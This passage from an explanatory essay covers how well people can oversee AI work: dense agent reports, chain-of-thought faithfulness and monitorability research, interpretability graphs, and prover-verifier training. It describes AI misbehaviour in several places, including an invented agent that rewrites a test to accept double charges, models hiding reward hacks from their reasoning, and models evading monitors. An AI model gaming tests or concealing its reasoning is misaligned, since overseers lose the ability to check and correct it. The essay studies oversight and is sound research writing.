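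The user's goal made a larger difference. In finance, the odds of a request for clarification were about 2.6 times as high when the user wanted to learn about a subject, after adjusting for the other measured factors. They were about 25% lower when the user wanted to look up a simple fact. Replies that scored as easier to read on a standard formula led to slightly more requests for clarification. This is plausible because the formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, and short words can express a difficult idea.

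Wang and colleagues' study was observational, so it can't show that dense replies caused the confusion. Their method also misses anyone who misunderstood a reply without noticing, which is more dangerous for an overseer. Together the two studies suggest that density has a modest effect in news and everyday advice. Neither covered technical reports from coding agents, where the effect could well be larger.

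### Hard wording and hard ideas

Suppose the agent had noticed the shop's problem with late bank answers and reported it like this:

> The payment-retry timeout guard trusts a ten-second silence banks sometimes break late, so slow successes double-charge.

A plainer version would be:

> If the bank does not answer within ten seconds, the code treats the payment as failed and tries it again. But a bank sometimes takes the money and answers late. The shop then charges the customer twice.

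The plain version has 37 words instead of 16. At the average reading speed that Cekini and colleagues predicted, the extra words take the engineer about five seconds to read. She learns from them that the code makes a second attempt, which the dense version leaves out. "Trusts" could equally have meant that the code keeps waiting or cancels the order. She can also check three claims separately, by looking for the ten-second limit in the code, asking the bank how often it answers late, and running a test order with a delayed answer to see whether a second charge appears.

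Plain wording can make even a technical subject much easier to understand. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson concluded in 2022 that legal language is hard to process because of poor writing rather than specialized concepts. Users can already ask a model to follow plain-language rules, and developers can reward clear explanations in training.

Readers may also get used to the dense style. Deng finds that people who know it can understand an agent's compressed output at once, and has caught himself using some of its expressions. Familiarity helps with unfamiliar terms like "load-bearing." It is less likely to help with a phrase that has two possible meanings, because an engineer who knows the style still has to work out which one the agent intended. An auditor or manager who rarely deals with coding agents would have to learn the style first. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI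 writing has become harder to read. This is why*, adds that if text keeps getting denser, it will eventually exceed what human working memory can handle.

Better prose can't remove the difficulty of the ideas. If the retry code uses mathematics that the engineer never studied, she can learn from a plain explanation what the method is supposed to guarantee and which assumptions it needs. She may then notice that one of them is false for her shop, but she still can't check that the guarantee follows from the assumptions.

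## Whether people can follow a model's written reasoning

The engineer may also be able to read the agent's chain of thought, which can explain choices that its summary leaves out. She can ask whether she can follow it, whether it reflects the process that led to the code, and whether it contains what an overseer needs to know. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies. Reasoning text can be easy to follow and still show no sign of these.

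Suppose the new payment code sometimes charged customers twice. A test caught the fault, and the agent changed the test to accept two charges. The engineer needs to know about that change. Each of these invented lines of reasoning has only one of the three properties.

| Reasoning text | What actually happened | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "Banks recommend a five-minute wait, so I will set the limit to 300 seconds." | The agent copied the number from an older file. The text doesn't mention the test. | Legibility |
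| "n3 480>300 clip, n4 stop" | The agent did work out the waiting times this way. The text doesn't mention the test. | Faithfulness |
| "dblchg exp 1→2, stale fixture" | The agent changed the test because the new code failed it. The test was not out of date. | Monitorability |

The last line is hard to read and gives a false reason, but a monitoring program could still find it by searching for changes to what a test accepts.

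In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for security flaws in code, and a jury of other AI models judged each analysis. The jury could see the code, the reasoning text, the final answer and a correct reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had marked incorrect, the jury marked only 4 incorrect.

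The jury unanimously accepted one analysis in which a model argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. Two human reviewers rejected it. The argument was wrong because a null character marks the end of a text in the programming language C. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

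The reasoning may still have been faithful despite the jury's failure. When the researchers suppressed the part of one model's internal activity associated with spotting a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random parts. This is modest evidence that the step the model wrote down influenced its answer.

In a second study, models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor therefore worked even though no one had shown that the reasoning text was faithful. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning text may not have helped the monitor.

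### Testing reasoning text on weaker models

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how easily a less capable reader can use a model's reasoning. The readers were two small language models without special training in reasoning, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers gave a small model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning about a problem and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with increasingly long beginnings, from 2% of the text up to all of it.

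The main measure of transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. If the model answers correctly 20% of the time after reading a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 55%. A text that skips necessary steps scores poorly because the small model can't fill them in.

A second score measures how evenly the help is spread through the text. If p(x) is the share of cases in which the small model first succeeds after x% of the text, the score over the 50 cut-off points is

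−Σ p(x) log p(x) / log 50

The score is 0 if the small model always succeeds at the same point, and 1 if every point is equally likely. It is low for a text that gives away the answer in its first sentence, and for one that has every important step at the end.

The study covered more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. To compare the models fairly, the researchers calculated transfer utility only on problems that all 12 had solved.

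| Model | Rank for transfer utility | Accuracy | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 70% | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 2 | 58% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 70% | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 51% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 57% | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 64% | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 49% | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8 | 53% | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 76% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 10 | 68% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 81% | 4 |
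| Magistral-Small | 12 | 62% | 2 |

More accurate models did not tend to write more legible reasoning. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2, which was third in accuracy, came first. But the evidence that accuracy and legibility conflict is weak. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation calculated from the models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models.

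Length mattered more. The four models with the most useful reasoning also wrote the most, and length correlated with transfer utility at 0.68. OpenReasoning used 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. This fits the idea that dense summaries save words by leaving things out. Length can't explain everything, though, because the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it.

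The researchers also had small models act as monitors, judging whether a piece of reasoning was correct. A score of 1 means the monitor caught every error and raised no false alarms. When the errors in mathematics were the stronger models' own, monitors scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2's reasoning, 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. The gap may exist partly because a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are subtler. When the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the scores were much closer, at 0.93, 0.90 and 0.83.

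On the science questions, transfer utility did not predict how well monitors performed once the researchers accounted for length. A reader can recheck a line of arithmetic, but a claim about how a molecule behaves is hard to check for anyone who doesn't know the chemistry, however clearly the model writes it.

Ordinary training may do little to improve this kind of legibility. Developers use programs called reward models to score a model's output during training. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models and found that, among correct answers, the scores had almost no relationship to transfer utility.

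### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

Like an overseer, a small model has to rely on the text for steps it couldn't have worked out alone. It can also read thousands of unfinished arguments, far more than human volunteers would agree to read. The two small models ranked the 12 authors almost identically, so the results probably reflect the texts more than the quirks of one reader.

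But a small model doesn't get tired or bored by long text, as a person might. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens per problem, and they often repeated themselves. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and ordinary reading speed, a person would need 11 to 14 minutes to read the reasoning for a single exam question. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning would take about two minutes. An engineer with limited time might understand more from the shorter text, even with some steps missing.

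The test also measures something narrower than understanding. A small model can complete a half-finished equation without understanding what the equation is for, but an overseer often has to ask whether the agent should have been solving that problem at all. People also have knowledge that a small model lacks. The engineer knows that banks sometimes answer late, and may spot a false assumption in a text that a small model would continue.

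In a rare direct comparison, Li and colleagues gave a human expert exactly the material that the AI jury had seen. The expert's verdicts agreed moderately with those of the first human reviewer, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15, although its members were far more capable than Phi-3-Mini. AI systems and people can evidently judge the same reasoning very differently.

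Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, which they name as a limitation. Their ranking is good evidence about which models write out their steps but weak evidence about which ones people can follow. They also had to leave out the leading commercial models because the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that such summaries can omit the uncertainty and reversals in the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

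### Why reasoning text was informative in the first place

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on reading a model's reasoning text for signs that it intends to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and acknowledged that some misbehavior would go unnoticed. They also asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect the readability of reasoning text.

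In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why the method works. The first is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token it writes. If a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division, so the text is part of the computation. The second reason is that models had trouble keeping information out of their reasoning text even when instructed to.

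Korbak also listed four ways in which the opportunity to follow models' reasoning could end. The reasoning could drift from readable English. Developers could train the written reasoning directly, so that it comes to contain whatever they reward. Training on other things, such as final answers, could change the reasoning indirectly. New designs could let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

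Early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, the company reported in March 2026 that leading models still had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

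Schulz (2025) shows how a developer could build a safety argument on this method. The developer would first show that a model has no dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous ability that depends on written reasoning. The first step fails if the model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers have begun to measure how hard a problem models can solve this way.

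### Hard problems with no written working

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, described how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode without effective intervention. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covered AISI's tests of leading models before release. It reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

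One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models got past monitors more often in tests than earlier ones did.

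The minutes measure how hard the problem is, not how long the model took. A student who works for 40 minutes usually fills a page or two that a teacher can check line by line, but when GPT-6 Astra answers directly, people can check only the answer.

This doesn't show that the model leaves out its working when it is free to write. The overnight payment change would take a person far longer than 40 minutes, so an agent probably still has to write down much of its plan. But many decisions within the job are small. A programmer would take a minute or two to decide to make a test accept two charges, and a model that can do mathematics that would take a person 40 minutes without writing anything down may be able to decide this the same way.

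Researchers were already arguing about GPT-6 Astra in September. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how much of a model's reasoning is visible. Constantin adds that a European Union code of practice calls for developers to file this information with the EU's AI Office.

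### How training changes the text

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined where the change comes from. It used two proxies that are easier to measure than monitorability itself. One is how well a model performs without written reasoning. The other is controllability, or how far a model can shape its reasoning text when told to. An increase in either is a bad sign for monitoring.

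| Change in how developers build a model | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining, the first stage of training | Better performance without written reasoning |
| Some changes to the network's architecture | Better performance without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs | Can increase control over the reasoning text |
| Training on text that other models wrote | Can increase control over the reasoning text |

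The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p₁ in the first position, p₂ in the second and so on, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. Lower perplexity is better, and developers work hard to reduce it.

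draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. If this is right, developers lose some of the value of reasoning text just by making models better at the basic task of pretraining, even if none of them intends to. The evidence is a correlation, however, and larger networks tend to have both lower perplexity and room for more internal steps.

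Architecture is more clearly a choice developers make. A looped transformer runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more steps in sequence without putting them into words. This weakens the first of Korbak's two reasons. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra has this design.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model may be able to control its reasoning text but never do so in ordinary use. Controllability also doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scored higher on controllability than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

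Cheng also quotes Google's evidence from a small experimental training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning text. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The model's reasoning left out 11.2% of the hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions also rose by 26%, so the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

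Rewarding a model for writing clearer reasoning can remove the parts that an overseer most needs to see. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by not rewarding the reasoning text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its early reasoning model o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Hiding it may have kept the reasoning more honest, but only OpenAI could read it.

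Pachocki now describes OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning text as "progressively diminishing." He attributes this to the two trends that the November study measured and to the way agents work. Agents' reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so it is becoming harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Pachocki co-authored the November study, so his account is not independent of it. AISI's tests are more independent, and they support the same conclusion.

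He does not think the problem is insurmountable, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) provides some evidence for that view. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose an agent is equally likely to keep or delete a payment record, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning lets a reader predict the choice with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53.

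The method improved monitorability in all three test models. Their reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and one had learned to compress it. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one.

But a text can be highly informative without being legible. A private shorthand that always revealed whether the agent would delete the record would score well, even if the engineer couldn't read it. It is also unclear whether the method works on a model that can solve 40-minute problems without writing any text.

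### What the engineer loses

Reasoning text is often the shortest account of why a system acted as it did. If the overnight run produced 50,000 words of it, the engineer would need a little over three hours to read it all, compared with nearly seventeen for the code. She could also search it for the decision she cares about.

For example, nothing in the code explains the 300-second limit. If the agent wrote, while choosing the limit, that most bank outages end within five minutes, the engineer knows the reason and can check whether it's true of her bank. If the agent wrote nothing at the time, any reason it gives later may be unrelated to the choice. Researchers can look for the reason in the model's internal activity, but that is far harder than reading a sentence.

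If people couldn't follow a model's written reasoning, some of an overseer's work would be largely unaffected. A test for double charges works equally well whether or not the agent explained itself. But unwanted aims would be much harder to notice. In the Bun rewrite, long comments helped give away the shortcuts. Without them, Sumner would have had to find the empty functions among a million lines of code.

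People who have to answer for a result would also be worse off. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. If the shop charges customers twice, the engineer can still find the lines of code that did it and refund the money. Without a record of the agent's reasoning, she may never find out whether it misunderstood how banks work or knew about the fault and changed the test to hide it. She would need to know which before letting the agent work on payments again.

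## Explaining what happens inside a model to people

The agent's internal activity might reveal whether it knew about the double charges, even if its reasoning text doesn't. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of calculation before it writes each token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and describe it in words people understand.

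### From activity to labels

Many of a model's artificial neurons, the units that produce these numbers, respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that match a concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic found features by training a second network to imitate part of the model. The training penalizes this network for using many of its millions of units at once, which tends to make each unit stand for something recognizable. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest such network had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active for each token.

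To label a feature, a person reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. A language model can write labels from the same examples, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. They then calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and drew the result as an attribution graph, which shows how the model arrived at a single token. Finally, they grouped features that played the same role. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts became one box in the diagram.

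### How Claude added 36 and 59

One of the published circuits (sets of connected features that together produce an answer) adds 36 and 59. To find out what each feature did, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

The graph shows where that feature gets its input. The influence of one feature on another is

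influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

and a feature becomes active when the influences on it add up to more than its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5, while "ends in 9" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Their influences are 1.0 and 1.2. If the threshold is 1.5, neither is enough alone, but together they reach 2.2 and activate the feature for "6 plus 9."

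To add 36 and 59, Claude works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately. One path finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is somewhere near 92. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so Claude answers 95.

This account comes from the imitation network, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6," Claude answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The account is broadly right but doesn't predict every detail.

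In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for its answer contained the same features as before. Claude had probably learned to describe addition from human explanations, and had separately learned a different method of adding. An agent could similarly give the engineer a wrong account of its work without intending to mislead her.

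The method has also revealed an unwanted aim. Researchers had trained a version of the model to please the reward models that scored it, including by exploiting their known biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate." Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing these biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. When they suppressed those features, the answer changed to vegetables. But they already knew about the aim, which gave them a big advantage over an overseer who doesn't know what to look for.

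### How long a graph takes to read

An attribution graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. After researchers prune the least influential parts, the graph often still has hundreds of nodes (mostly features) and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues compared four levels of pruning on one prompt about an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the pruned graph.

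| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader therefore has to choose between a graph that is easier to understand and one that explains more. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the experiments that confirm it. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

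These figures make the method impractical for reading all of an agent's work. If each of the 12,000 lines in the overnight change has ten tokens, tracing every token at an hour each would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 working years, compared with seventeen hours to read the code. In practice, a specialist might trace only the eight tokens that matter most, such as the one where the agent changed the test to accept two charges. At the reported success rate, the specialist would spend one or two working days and understand about two of the eight. The number could well be lower, because the prompts in the study were mostly short, and graphs grow with the length of the text.

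The success rate dates from March 2025 and applies to one small model. Neuronpedia, a site where researchers share such graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind. The method therefore works outside Anthropic too.

### What the graphs leave out

Some of the missing parts are the ones an overseer would most want to see. The imitation network reproduced the inner activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an error of about 22%, which the graph shows as nodes that nobody can interpret. When the researchers traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were these error nodes, and they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. People who want to misuse a model or test its limits are especially likely to write such unusual text.

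The original method also didn't explain attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words to draw on. For example, when Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude had marked B as correct, but not how it recognized 1945 as the right year. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover attention.

Labels can also be wrong. Working only from examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9." They discovered the mistake because they could check every possible sum, but nobody can check every possible case of a concept like deception. Even a correct label doesn't show whether changing the feature would change what the model does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict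 this.

Lindsey and colleagues consider it very likely that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only slight evidence that the model is safe. A positive finding is much more useful. If a specialist found a feature for concealment active where the agent changed the shop's test, and suppressing that feature made the agent report the fault, the engineer would have good reason to think the change was deliberate.

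### Labels written by another model

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit interpretation as an ad hoc process that takes a lot of expert analysis, and presents a system that automates it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tests a simpler approach on Gemma 2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five pieces of text that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

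The researchers compared these automatic groups with the ones people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a summary of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. When the groups were of similar size, the model was right 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. In a test that used pieces of text instead of features, it was right 82% of the time for both.

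These results suggest that the automatic groups are at least as coherent as the human ones when assessed by a language model. Nobody tested whether people learn more from the automatic groups. The comparison may also favor those groups, because GPT-5 mini sorted features using only their descriptions, not their connections. A person may group two features because they have the same function in the circuit, even if their descriptions differ a lot.

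The automatic labels worked well for simple chains of facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. On 100 such questions, the system found the intermediate step 97 times. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so it would probably not have produced the account of how Claude added 36 and 59.

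Automation makes it much cheaper to search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues' system labeled 1,000 graphs for roughly $50, a job that would have taken people 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another language model picked the ten most interesting graphs for people to read, and two were worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North," and Gemma's next word was "Fork." Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that Gemma was already preparing to name a river. People never looked at the other 990 graphs, so they don't know what the language model overlooked.

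### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Labels work only for concepts that people already have. If a model relies on an idea that nobody has thought of, the examples that activate it may look unrelated, and a person has no word for what they share. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach people such ideas instead of labeling them.

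They used AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, without any human games. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. At each position, its network also produces thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights v such that

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step, where z stands for the network's numbers and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The weights then measure something that the chosen line has more of, which might be a reason for choosing it. Among the weights that met this condition, the researchers preferred those that used few of the numbers. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because ideas that the program learned late are likely to be advanced.

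Most of the candidates were useless for teaching, some because they were familiar ideas and others because they applied to a single position. For each candidate, the researchers therefore looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if this version then did better on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

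Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, first solving four puzzles per concept (a number inferred from the reported totals). They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

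| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the defenses around the black king, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's moves and two of four afterwards.

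Another concept involved giving up material for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

### What four experts can show

Every grandmaster improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. But one player accounted for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Without that player, the score rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could plausibly be due to chance. The new puzzles may also have been easier.

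The study had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or learned to distrust the natural move, without grasping any particular concept. The researchers did make this comparison with their machine student, which learned more from examples of the concept than from random positions. The scores may also understate what people learned, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

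A study of four grandmasters is enough to make it plausible that some experts can learn some ideas from a machine that plays better than they do. It can't establish how many of the machine's ideas are teachable, especially since the researchers had already discarded the ones their machine student didn't learn. The researchers chose grandmasters because these ideas were likely to be just within their reach, so we can't conclude much about ordinary players from the results.

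The grandmasters also learned only from examples, and no one defined the concepts for them. A player can find AlphaZero's move without being able to explain why it is right, like the engineer who correctly predicts what a function returns. That may be enough to win a game, but someone responsible for a decision has to be able to explain it.

Kim has since proposed that models do more of the explaining. In a 2025 paper, Kim, John Hewitt and three co-authors described "agentic interpretability," in which a model works out what a person understands during a conversation and uses this to help the person understand the model better. They compare such a model to a good teacher, whose success depends on what the student learns. If the engineer wrongly believes that the wait between payment attempts keeps doubling, the model could notice and ask her what happens after the third failure.

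A conversation could adapt to her in a way that a graph with 55 nodes can't. But it depends on the model's account of itself, which was wrong even about how it added 36 + 59. Kim and co-authors acknowledge that their approach gives up some completeness and is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. It could help an overseer understand a cooperative model, but not establish whether a model is cooperative.

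### Ideas that people may never learn

Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, argue that people should treat AI as a teacher as well as a tool, and learn how a program beat them at Go instead of just lamenting the defeat. It is unclear how much people can learn this way. Part of AlphaZero's strength comes from calculating far more than a person can, and that ability cannot be taught. Some of its ideas may be teachable but of little use to people, because they lead to positions that only a machine can handle.

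The physicist Mario Krenn, at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this a "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, since the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he hopes that tools, perhaps including AI systems, can break such solutions into manageable parts.

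Two computer scientists simplified the AI proof about 3SUM, which gives that hope some support. Dividing a solution into parts helps most when the parts are largely independent, but the difficulty could lie in how they interact, as with the shop's double charges. Physicists might follow each of a thousand steps without finding an overall idea they can grasp.

*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) suggests that some loss of legibility may be inevitable if AI systems are to make real breakthroughs. Carter, a computational biologist, argues that AI systems have no inherent reason to keep to human concepts, and that past scientific revolutions also replaced the concepts of their time. Carter calls for a "translation layer" rather than a slowdown in AI research. This layer would include AI systems that specialize in explaining discoveries instead of making them.

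Teaching such discoveries would be harder than teaching chess. AlphaZero can choose a move in as many positions as a teacher needs, but, as Newsroom America notes, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be unhappy with a method they could use but not fully explain to colleagues.

How much this matters depends on what people want from a discovery. Carter argues that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret, but also points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors can rely on it because trials measured what it does to patients. Krenn's objection is much stronger in physics, where people mainly want an explanation. Even in medicine, a trial is possible only if people know which outcome to measure. If an AI system's discovery also changed what counts as the disease, doctors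 would have to understand at least that change before they could test the treatment.

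## Training models to produce work that is easier to check

Carter's translation layer would explain an AI system's work after the fact. A developer could also train the system to produce work that people can check more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve grade-school arithmetic problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The small model stood in for a human reader, as in the later tests of reasoning text by Roytburg and colleagues. The researchers then tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check.

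### A game between two models

The method builds on a game that Cem Anil and co-authors described in 2021. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and the small model, called the verifier, scores them. The prover's instructions assign it either a helpful role, in which it has to solve the problem correctly, or a sneaky role, in which it has to give a wrong answer that looks right. Every problem has a known answer, so a program can check which solutions are correct.

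Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions to one half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in the other half, and the verifier scores them.
3. Training rewards the prover for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and for convincing wrong ones in the sneaky role. It stops when the sneaky solutions score as high as the correct ones.
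4. The newly trained prover writes solutions to the verifier's problems, and the researchers add these to the verifier's training material.

Both models then start the next round from their original versions, so only the verifier's training material changes. If V is the score of a solution, the verifier's training raises

1 / (1 + e^−(V(correct) − V(wrong)))

which is the estimated probability that the correct solution is the better one. Scores of 3 and 2, for example, give 73%.

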